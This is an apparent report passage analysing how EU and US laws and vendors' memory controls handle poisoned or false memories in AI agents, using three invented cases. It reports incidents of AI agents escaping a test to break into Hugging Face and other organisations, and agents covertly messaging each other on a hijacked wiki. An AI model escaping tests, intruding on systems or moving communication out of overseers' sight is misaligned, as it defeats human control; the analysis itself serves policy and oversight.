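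Most of the Act, including the article on fines, applies only from 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reports, and publish details of the flaws they have repaired. Tenable's researcher spent a week looking for the right inbox, and a researcher in that position could then cite the Act.

Some vendors may hesitate to report because a report creates a record of what they knew. Under the Act, notifying does not in itself increase liability. However, the Act does not bar the facts in a report from being used as evidence, so an injured user could still ask a court to order the vendor to hand over its copy of the report.

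### Which hosted agents the Act covers

Many agents run on the vendor's servers, where the Act applies only in part. It covers remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. Recital 11 gives the example of a mobile app that needs a database supplied by its manufacturer. A memory store on the vendor's servers that supports a phone app seems to fit, because the app would have no memory without it.

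The EU Cyber Resilience Act probably does not cover an agent that people use only through a browser. Orrick reports that the European Commission's guidance, which does not bind courts, applies the Act only to software that users receive and run on their own systems. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* likewise treats downloaded apps as covered and web applications as not covered, unless the web application supports a covered product.

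The major assistants have phone or desktop apps, so their vendors can seldom rely on this gap when the app and the website share one memory store. The gap matters more for smaller vendors. If the bookkeeping agent in case 1 is only a website, its vendor may have no duty under the Act, even though the firm loses the same €18,000.

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, may fill part of the gap. According to Recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 covers cloud services, including software supplied online, from medium-sized and larger companies. NIS2 requires reports of significant incidents on a similar timetable. A small start-up that sells a browser-based agent could fall outside both laws.

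### Logs and incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. These systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That would be long enough for a memory that causes harm after three weeks. But the Act requires logs of events that help identify risks, and doesn't expressly mention changes to an agent's memory. A vendor could log every decision about a job applicant without recording when the agent first stored the false note that the applicant couldn't work full days.

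Providers of high-risk systems must also give deployers instructions that explain the system's limits and how to read its logs. They must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died, but they do not have to tell the person harmed. Serious incidents include serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

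None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products with their own safety laws, such as lifts. Even then, the agents in the three invented cases would probably not count as high-risk.

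Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A vendor that builds an agent on someone else's model does not have this duty. A single poisoned memory would count as a serious incident only if it caused serious harm that someone could trace to the model.

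### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can demand information and, if the answers are inadequate, test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. On 1 September, the Commission announced that it had sent questions to more than 30 companies. This was a preliminary step, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) links it to that summer's incidents.

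In those incidents, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Nobody has reported that corrupted memory played a part, but the inquiry shows how the new powers work. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests covering security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

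*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing their replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both intrusions happened during tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the reporting duty begins when a model goes on the market, whereas OpenAI blames the Hugging Face intrusion mainly on a model it never released. A vendor could use neither argument if its product corrupted the memory it stores for a paying customer.

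A related episode shows the limits of reporting. OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages to one another there. Outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, called it misalignment, and later sent the Commission an incident report. A Commission spokesperson would not give the report's date, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came "without undue delay". The Next Web points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without measurable harm. Many poisoned memories also have no obvious reporting deadline until the agent acts on them.

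### Altered memories as personal data breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers some false memories as well as leaks. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or access to them. An outsider who rewrites a user's stored medical history, as Babo did in the ZombieAgent demonstration, causes such a breach by altering personal data, even if no data leave the account and only one person is affected.

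The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the national data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them directly, in plain language and without undue delay. For a consumer assistant, the controller is normally the vendor. When a business uses an agent on its customers' data, the controller is normally the business. The vendor must then inform the business, which decides whether to tell its customers.

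The definition of a breach of security is better read to include a planted memory, because neither the user nor the vendor authorised a stranger to change the record, and security is meant to prevent unauthorised changes. A vendor would argue that there was no breach, since the agent read a document the user supplied and saved a note, as its designers intended.

In case 3, the clearest breach, an update accidentally destroyed health data and the loss could injure someone, so the vendor should warn the user. In case 1, the altered bank details are not personal data if the supplier is a company, so the firm may have no right to a warning under the GDPR. If the supplier is a self-employed electrician, the details are personal data, but the law protects the electrician rather than the firm. The false note in case 2 is inaccurate personal data, which the GDPR treats as an error to correct, not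 as a security breach.

American breach laws are narrower. California requires notice when someone acquires certain kinds of personal information without authorisation, and most states have similar rules. An attacker who adds a false fact to an agent's memory and takes nothing would rarely trigger these laws.

### Frontier AI laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three laws define the term identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, which ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test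 designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the break-in at Hugging Face had to be reported under these laws. A forged invoice in an agent's memory is much further from meeting the definition. The allergic reaction in case 3 is a bodily injury, but the injury categories cover injuries from events such as stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, not from a faulty memory update. An agent that hides a planted note from its user doesn't fall under the deception category either, because that category requires deception of the developer.

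Since January 2026, California has required developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to tell the people affected.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Who must be told | Deadline | Would a poisoned memory count? |
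|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerability | Reliable evidence of malicious use | CSIRT and ENISA; affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix; none stated for users | Yes, if the product is covered and the attack was real |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | Harm, or possible harm, to the protection of important data | CSIRT and ENISA; affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month; none stated for users | Probably, if the entry was important; some faulty updates may count too |
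| NIS2 | Significant incident at a covered cloud service | National authority or CSIRT; customers where appropriate | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Only if the damage or disruption is considerable |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Serious harm, or breach of fundamental rights law | National authority | 15 days at most; 10 after a death | Only in a high-risk use with a serious result |
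| AI Act, most powerful models | Serious incident | AI Office | Without undue delay | Rarely |
| GDPR, notice to authority | Breach of security affecting personal data, unless risk is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | Yes, if the entry is about a person |
| GDPR, notice to individuals | The same, with a high risk | The people concerned | Without undue delay | Yes, for entries such as health information |
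| California breach law | Unauthorised acquisition of listed personal information | The people concerned | 30 days | Not if the attacker only adds or changes an entry |
| California frontier AI law | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Almost never |
| New York frontier AI law (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | State regulator | 72 hours | Almost never |

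### When the user must be told

Two European rules give users the best chance of a warning. The GDPR requires notice to people whom a data breach is likely to put at high risk. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident and any steps they can take. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but if the manufacturer takes too long, the CSIRT may inform users itself. The CSIRT may also require a public announcement where the public needs to know.

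Both duties begin only when the vendor becomes aware of a flaw or incident, which limits how much they can prevent. In case 1, the firm is probably the first to notice, when its real supplier asks for the money. The firm's complaint could lead to a warning for other customers whose agents have read similar invoices but not yet paid them. The firm would get a warning in time only if another victim had complained first.

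An American user whose agent stored false information will often have no right to a warning under any of these laws. The vendor might still owe a warning under negligence law, product liability law or its contract, but the user would have to establish that afterwards in court.

### How much to disclose, and to whom

Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting laws should cover more events, including some that have not yet caused harm. Their best argument is that the present laws are circular. A developer has to report an event only if it shows deception or a greater risk of catastrophe, but often nobody can tell whether it does without investigating. They suggest light reports for a wide range of events and detailed ones for a few. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants to go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. cep's *The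 OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* compares the handling of the Hugging Face break-in unfavourably with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents, including those on test flights. The public knows only what two companies chose to reveal about the break-in.

Publishing a flaw can help attackers, depending on what the vendor discloses. Criminals can use a working example of text that gets past one product's checks on the day it appears. Even confidential reports carry some risk, since the EU's platform will collect details of unrepaired flaws in one place. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls such a registry an extraordinary target. The law partly accounts for this risk by letting a CSIRT delay passing a report to other countries on justified security grounds, for instance while coordinated disclosure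 is under way.

A notice to the affected user need not explain how to reproduce the attack. The vendor could tell the user, for example, that on 3 March an outside document changed a supplier's stored account number, and that the agent used the new number for one payment. The user could then call the bank, and an attacker would learn almost nothing. The general method is already public after the experiments of 2026. Indefinite secrecy is harder to justify, and memory poisoning could easily lead to it because a vendor can always say that no complete fix exists yet. A fixed period, such as the customary 90 days, therefore suits this problem better than a rule that waits for a complete fix.

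Too many notices would also do harm, because people stop reading them. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues where GPT-5.5's later task was unrelated to the planted instruction, a notice for every stored falsehood would have produced 85 warnings, although only 2 actions changed. But a notice sent only after the agent acts would come too late when the action involves a payment or a meal. A sensible threshold would require an immediate notice when the false entry concerns money, health or the deletion of files, or when the agent has already acted on it. For a minor entry, such as a planted preference for a brand of coffee, the vendor could remove it and list the change where the user can find it. The Commission has also been worried about excessive reporting, and in November 2025 it proposed that companies notify data protection authorities only of high-risk breaches and have 96 hours to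 do so.

Authorities and researchers need different information than users do. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which companies could combine and anonymise. For agents with memory, these reports could include the number of planted entries the vendor found, how many of them led to an action, and how long repairs took. Insurers could use these figures to price cover, and courts would have a better basis than laboratory success rates for judging how likely an attack was. However, vendors that search hardest would report the most entries, so a ranking based on raw totals would make careful vendors look worse.

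Every reporting rule that depends on a vendor's awareness is weaker when the vendor keeps poor records. A vendor that doesn't record where memories came from will rarely discover that one was planted, so it will rarely have anything to report. If it does learn of an attack, it cannot tell which users were affected and must warn everyone or nobody. A vendor with good records can warn only the few users affected, but it also takes on reporting duties that a less careful competitor avoids. Wider reporting duties would therefore do little for users unless the law also required vendors to record where memories came from.

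## What users can see of an agent's memory today

A vendor may record where its agent's memories came from without showing that record to users. What users can check depends on the product's controls and on data protection law, which gives people in Europe and California rights over the information companies hold about them.

### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

ChatGPT's memory has had three versions, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the latest. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, a list of items that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a cue such as "remember". Users could read the list and delete any item. OpenAI now concedes that these items tended to become outdated and eventually wrong.

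In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past conversations and writes memories from them without being asked. OpenAI calls this "dreaming", a name OpenClaw also uses. At first it only supplemented the list of saved memories. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began to release a version that can work without the list (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). Users of this version see a memory summary that covers their work, hobbies and plans, and they can enter corrections.

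The new version updates memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" when the trip ends, so that ChatGPT stops suggesting restaurants there. But if the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the same update would create a false memory. This is the error in case 2, where a planned backup was recorded as finished. OpenAI tests whether the system recalls useful facts, follows preferences and keeps up with passing time. None of these tests directly measures how many memories are supported by what the user said.

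Some users objected to the change. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user named Deltarune complained that an automatic summary can't preserve precise details and exceptions. Another user feared that detailed notes on medication and follow-up dates would shrink to a line about insomnia and sleep medicine. Someone signing as "Mark G.", apparently an OpenAI employee, replied that the summary was not intended to replace saved memories. Some users can still switch back to the list of saved memories, which OpenAI labels "legacy".

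These complaints come from people with elaborate set-ups and don't show how often details disappear. But lost details are a problem for anyone who later has to prove what an agent remembered. A user with a list can point to the false item and save a copy of it, while a user with a summary may find only a general sentence that is accurate but incomplete.

### Searching ChatGPT for a false memory

OpenAI openly states in *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, that the memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. A user who reads the whole summary and finds no errors therefore can't conclude that the memory is correct. For example, a note that someone has backed up their photos is the kind of small detail that a summary would leave out. If OpenAI blamed a user for failing to correct such a note,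 the user could cite this page in response.

ChatGPT may also list sources below a response, such as a past chat, a saved memory, a file or a connected email. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response, so a user who corrects a listed source may leave the real cause in place and get the same wrong answer again. The list appears with the response, which is too late if the agent has already deleted something. ChatGPT omits the list from conversations shared through a link, so a user sending evidence to a lawyer would also need a screenshot.

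The third limit is time. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging, but does not promise to keep them. If a user discovers a false memory after a loss, deletes it and sees a lawyer five weeks later, the user's copy is gone and OpenAI's probably is too. It is safer to copy the entry before deleting it. Some plans also offer a version history for saved memories, which would help in this situation.

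Removing a false memory from ChatGPT can take several steps, because the same information may be in the summary, the saved list, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but leaves the source in place. A user could easily mistake this for deletion and only make the false memory harder to notice.

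### Claude, Gemini, Copilot and OpenClaw

Of the hosted assistants, Claude comes closest to showing users a complete list of what it remembers. Anthropic stores Claude's memory as short files, one per topic, and says that users can see everything Claude remembers and edit or delete each file. Claude cites and links to any old conversation it draws on. Anthropic describes no similar link from a topic file to the remark it came from, and that remark may be gone, since a memory remains after its source chat is deleted. Data exports include the memory. On business accounts, the owner cannot open an employee's memories in the product, but administrators can export them.

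Google added a similar page to Gemini in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a summary sorted into categories such as work, relationships and interests. Users can edit or delete details and check a history of changes. Google officially limits the feature to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country. The history could settle a dispute over a faulty update if it shows the old wording and includes changes that Google's software made.

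Google warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that if a user deletes an email in Gmail, Gemini may take days to reflect the change. During that time, an agent could keep using a forged invoice from the deleted email.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which people mostly use at work, has several layers of memory with different controls. Employees can see a list of saved memories and delete them one by one, though Microsoft says Copilot also merges and updates entries by itself. Copilot also draws inferences from past chats. Microsoft tells users who want to remove these to switch off the whole chat-history setting or contact their IT administrator. If users switch the setting back on within 30 days, Copilot restores the deleted inferences, including any false ones they had wanted to remove.

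Copilot also forms memories from messages and emails. itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, says users can view these memories with links to their sources, which is more than most assistants offer. But users can delete one only by deleting the original message, so an employee whose Copilot has misread an accurate email would have to delete a business record to correct the mistake. In October 2026, Microsoft extended the feature to Teams chats and meeting transcripts. According to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026), users and administrators can only turn this personalisation on or off.

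Employers can see more of Copilot's memory than employees can. Microsoft explains that the memory sits in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where administrators can search, export and delete both saved and inferred memories. Changes to memory are not recorded in the audit log. Microsoft has partly filled that gap with the version history it announced in *RM569612* (2026), a product roadmap entry where investigations are listed as one purpose. In October, Asböck (2026) reported in *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* that administrators can now set a policy to keep earlier versions of edited or deleted memories for a set period. The user in case 3 lacks this kind of old copy. It exists only if the employer set up the policy before the loss, and consumers have no administrator to do so.

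OpenClaw's memory files are on the user's computer, so the user can read every line, correct it in a text editor and copy the folder. The daily notes are dated, which helps the user trace a sentence in the long-term file to its origin, unless the background process has reworded it beyond recognition. OpenClaw's users can lose the history more easily than Copilot's users can, because the agent can overwrite its memory files. They need their own backups that the agent can't change.

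Reading an agent's memory file can reveal instructions that asking the agent would miss. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work, then forgetting the instruction. For months the tool left out important preprints without showing an error. Illingworth found the cause by opening the memory file, and writes that asking the tool to state its rules would not have revealed it. This is one person's account, and the instruction was out of date rather than planted or invented. It supports users who say that a summary written by the model isn't enough, but also vendors who say that people rarely look at the controls they already have, since Illingworth could have read the file at any time.

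| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Microsoft 365 Copilot | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | No; the summary may omit details | Yes, by topic | Summary by category | Saved memories; administrators can also search inferences | Yes, in files |
| Source | Partial list under some responses | Links to past chats it cites | Not described | Links for memories from messages and emails | Dated notes, not always for condensed text |
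| Correction | Yes | Yes, per topic | Yes | Mostly by deleting an item or telling Copilot | Yes, in a text editor |
| Deletion | Yes, but other copies may remain | Yes, per topic | Yes | Saved items singly; chat inferences all at once | Yes, but notes may hold copies |
| History of changes | Saved memories, on some plans | Not described for users | Yes | Only under an administrator's policy | Only if the user keeps backups |
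| Export | Through a copy of account data | Yes | General data export; unclear for the summary | By administrators | Copy the files |

None of these vendors documents a complete chain from the original remark, through each rewrite, to the action the agent took. In case 2, Claude's list would best help the consumer find the false note, and Copilot's preserved versions would best help them prove how it had changed.

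### What 80 people's accounts contained

Vendors' documentation describes what a product should do, while *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had actually stored. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. The participants requested copies of their ChatGPT data under the GDPR's right of access and donated them. In these files, each use of the memory tool appears after the message that prompted it, so the researchers could compare each memory with what the user had written. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the users, and the other 15 had none.

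ChatGPT created 96% of these memories on its own. The researchers searched the preceding messages for requests containing words such as "remember", "save" or "forget", and found such requests for only 84 memories. This search would miss requests phrased differently, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in languages other than English, so the true share of requested memories may be somewhat higher. But it is very unlikely that most users had asked for most of their memories. OpenAI's rules allowed ChatGPT to save useful details unprompted, but a vendor can hardly treat such a memory as the user's own instruction.

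The researchers' other headline figure is that 84% of the memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said. This measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, not whether the memory is true. Suppose the consumer in case 2 had written "I'm going to back up the family photos to the cloud this weekend", and the agent stored "The user backed up the family photos to the cloud". Eight of the memory's ten words appear in the message, so it would count as 80% grounded, but it would be false because the user had only stated a plan. The history used for the comparison also included earlier memories, so a false memory could raise the score of a later one. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that prompted it, the overlap fell to 47%.

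In a second, more informative test, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, one user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, a reasonable guess that GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. The weakly supported and unsupported memories total about 185, or nearly three per user. Some of them may be accurate, because GPT-4o couldn't see files the users had uploaded. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 memories and mostly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings.

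That error rate is lower than the 17% to 21% Liu and Zhao found, but the two studies used different models, conversations and tests. Both suggest that most memories are sound but that a regular user should expect a few bad ones. These matter much more in an agent that can delete files than in an assistant that recommends music, where they hardly matter.

Dash, Wu and colleagues used a small sample and studied an older system, the saved memories that ChatGPT wrote during conversations before the release of June 2026. Their method relied on the mark that each memory left beside a particular message. A background process that combines many conversations might not leave such a mark, so researchers who repeat the study may find it harder to trace a memory to its source.

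### Rights under the GDPR

The study also shows that people can use the right of access to uncover memories. Under the GDPR, anyone can ask a company whether it holds personal data about them and get a copy, normally free and within a month, though the company can take two more months for complex requests. Companies must also correct false data on request and take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. They must erase data in certain situations, such as when a person withdraws the consent the company relied on. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory.

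These rights cover nearly everything an agent remembers about a consumer. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so a note about someone's taste in music counts if the vendor can link it to an account. Dash, Wu and colleagues classed only 28% of the memories as personal data, but they used a language model to search mostly for details such as names, health and social identity. A court would apply the broader definition.

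Inferences are also personal data. In a 2017 case about an exam candidate, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. Google's notice lists "personalised insights" and the model's "thinking steps" among the information the company collects, so a Gemini user could name both in a request.

Under the same ruling, accuracy depends on what the data are for. An exam candidate can't use the right of correction to improve wrong answers, because the script accurately records what the candidate knew that day. An agent's memory is meant to describe the user's situation, so a note recording a backup that never happened is inaccurate. The vendor can't use the difficulty of correcting a language model's parameters as an excuse, because the note is stored outside the model. Opinions are harder to correct. A user who objects to being remembered as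 disorganised may have trouble proving the opposite, but could ask the vendor to add the user's own statement.

Correction can also destroy evidence, because if the vendor overwrites the false note, nobody can later see what the agent relied on. The GDPR offers an alternative called restriction, under which the vendor keeps the data but mostly stops using them. A user can demand this while the vendor checks a disputed fact, or when the vendor would otherwise delete data the user needs for a legal claim. A user who has suffered a loss should normally ask for restriction before correction or erasure.

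The right to portability is narrower than the right of access. It lets people receive, in a machine-readable form, the data they provided and take it to another company. European regulators include data from observing how people used a service, but exclude what the company inferred. A user could therefore take the original remark about the photos to a competitor, but has no right to take the agent's false conclusion, although the right of access still covers it.

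Vendors' transfer tools go further than the law requires. In March 2026, Google introduced one that has another assistant summarize the user, who pastes the summary into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points out that no person wrote this summary and that it reflects a system's inferences about what the user meant more than what the user said. Moving memories this way can also remove the record of where they came from. A new assistant with source labels like those Motwani tested might treat the pasted text as the user's own statement, and so give a false note more weight than the old assistant did. Anthropic, which calls its import tool experimental, stores the imported details as separate edits that the user can review.

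### Explanations and abusive requests

A copy of a false memory doesn't show how the agent used it. For some automated decisions, the GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet case (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

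The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from their data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person could not understand either. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

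This kind of explanation would be very useful when a memory is corrupted. The vendor might have to tell the user that the agent would have asked before deleting the photos if its memory had not recorded a backup. That is close to the "but for" test that Jiang and colleagues used in their experiments.

The right to an explanation applies only to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A job applicant rejected by an agent with a false memory has a strong claim to one. The consumer in case 2 could argue that losing the only copy of a family archive is significant, but the vendor would answer that the agent was following a request to free up disk space and made no decision about the consumer. The vendor has the better argument, since the law's examples are refusals of credit and automated recruitment.

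People can also use the right of access to prepare a lawsuit. In 2023, the court held that a patient could demand a free first copy of their dental records, even though they wanted them for a possible claim. In March 2026, in a case involving the German optician Brillen Rottler, it held that a company may refuse even a first request if it proves that the person made it abusively, for example only to create grounds for compensation. That ruling should pose little risk to a consumer who has really lost photos, but the Commission's proposal of November 2025 poses more. It would let companies refuse, or charge for, requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data, and a vendor facing a product liability claim might argue that the consumer's request is abusive in this way.

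### California's equivalents

California's privacy law gives residents similar rights against larger companies, with some gaps that affect memories.

| Right | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Normally within one month; includes inferences | Within 45 days, or 90 with an extension; generally includes inferences |
| Accuracy | Company must take reasonable steps without being asked | No general duty; correction on request |
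| Correction | Yes | Yes |
| Erasure | In listed situations; can include inferences | Data collected from the person, so perhaps not inferences |
| Portability | Data the person provided | Data obtained from the person |

The law's definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can demand to see inferences a company generated itself, although the company does not have to reveal trade secrets, such as the method it used to draw them. Since 2025, the definition has also expressly covered information held in AI systems that can output it.

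Under regulations that took effect in January 2026, a company that keeps data for longer than a year must let people request information from before the last twelve months. A company that corrects information must also take measures to keep it corrected. That rule suits agents well, because a background process could otherwise reread the old conversation and write the same false memory again. From January 2027, companies that use automated technology for significant decisions, which include those about jobs, loans or housing but not the deletion of someone's photos, will have to explain on request how they used it.

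Californians generally can't sue a company for ignoring an access or correction request. They have to complain to the state's privacy agency or the attorney general. In the EU, people can complain to an authority and also go to court themselves.

### What the consumer in case 2 could demand

If the consumer lives in the EU and writes to the vendor the day after the agent deletes the photos, they can demand a copy of every memory about them, including inferences, along with the conversations and the record of the agent's actions. The vendor must also provide any information it has about the source of items it did not collect directly from the consumer. This arguably covers a false inference, since the consumer never said it. If the agent had uploaded any of the photos to the vendor's servers, the copy should include them.

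The consumer can also ask when the agent used the false note. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a Finnish bank customer was entitled to know when and why the bank's staff had looked up his data. Applying the ruling to software that retrieves a memory would extend it, but the purpose is the same. People need to know how a company has used their data to check whether that use was lawful.

The letter should ask the vendor to restrict the data and preserve all logs for a legal claim. The vendor has a month to answer, so it could delete a log that it keeps for at most 30 days before it replies. European data protection authorities advise companies to answer sooner when they would otherwise delete the data before the deadline. A clear request makes it harder for the vendor to claim that a deletion was routine.

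With luck, the reply will contain the remark about a planned backup, the note that the backup was done, and the command that deleted the archive. Those three documents would do much to establish the plausible case that the new product liability rules require before a court orders further disclosure.

The consumer would probably still lack some evidence. The right of access covers only data the vendor holds, so it doesn't extend to earlier wording that the software overwrote. The consumer can't be sure that the false note caused the deletion unless the vendor logged which memories it gave the model beforehand. The vendor's test results and records of similar errors in other accounts are not the consumer's personal data, so the right doesn't cover them. The GDPR also doesn't let the consumer send an independent expert to examine the vendor's system. A data protection authority can investigate,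 but it chooses its own cases.

The rights also depend on someone making a request. Before the loss, the consumer had no reason to suspect a false note about a backup, and the vendor's duty to keep data accurate did not require it to show the consumer each new memory. Breach notification rules would not have required a warning either.

If the agent had been a copy of OpenClaw on the consumer's own computer, the consumer would already have the memory files and could read the false note within minutes. But there might be no company holding the data that the consumer could send a request to, apart from the supplier of an online model. Any earlier version of the files that the agent had overwritten would exist only in a backup, which this consumer didn't keep.

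## Whether memory inspection and audit should be required

Under current law, the consumer in case 2 gets no warning of the false note and, even in Europe, gets only part of the evidence afterwards. Lawmakers who want to change this can choose among five duties, which differ in cost and in whom they help.

### Five duties and three cases

A law could require vendors to show users everything an agent has stored about them, along with the source of each memory, such as an email or a remark. It could also require vendors to keep old versions of memories, so that someone can see what changed and restore an earlier version, and to notify the user when the agent writes, changes or deletes something important. If someone has suffered harm, the law could require the vendor to open the provenance record to an independent examiner.

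| Duty | Case 1: forged bank details | Case 2: backup that never happened | Case 3: lost allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show all content | Helps if the bookkeeper looks within three weeks and knows the real number | Helps if the consumer looks and reads closely | Helps if the user notices that something is missing |
| Show sources | Reveals that the number came from an emailed invoice | Puts the remark about a plan next to the false note | No help, because the entry is gone |
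| Keep a history | Gives the old number, if there was one, and the date of the change | Restores the memory but not the photos | Proves the loss and lets the vendor restore the entry |
| Notify the user | Could prevent the payment | Helps only if the vendor treats the note as important | Could prevent the meal, if the duty covers deletions |
| Admit an examiner | Supports a contract or insurance claim | Supports a product liability claim | Could settle the dispute, if a history exists |

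Showing all memory content would have prevented a loss only if the victim had looked in time. A notice would have reached the firm three weeks before the payment, leaving time to phone the supplier. In case 3, the notice must cover entries that the vendor's own software removes. A duty limited to new memories would miss that removal, which was the most dangerous event in the three cases.

Case 2 is harder because a note about a finished backup looks trivial when the agent writes it. Asking the consumer just before the deletion would protect them better than notifying them weeks earlier.

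Keeping a history of the agent's memory and letting an examiner inspect it mostly help after the first loss. Each depends on the other, because an examiner will find little if the vendor has already overwritten the old memory, and a history does not help the injured person if nobody outside the company can read it.

### Whether people look at memory controls

Researchers have rarely observed people using memory controls, and tests of whether users can spot a false entry are hard to find. The closest study is *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 people used an assistant that already held 12 memories and 8 past conversations. Each participant sent the assistant a prepared message containing personal information, then had to act as if they did not want it to keep that information.

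Three of the 15 participants found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation, which in many products leaves the memory in place. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number and then checked whether it had. The assistant replied that it did not know the number, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

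The study had only 15 participants and used a prototype assistant. But all of them used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an assistant not to keep something, so they probably had more reason than most users to know where the controls were. They also knew there was something to remove, which users usually don't know when an assistant has stored a false memory.

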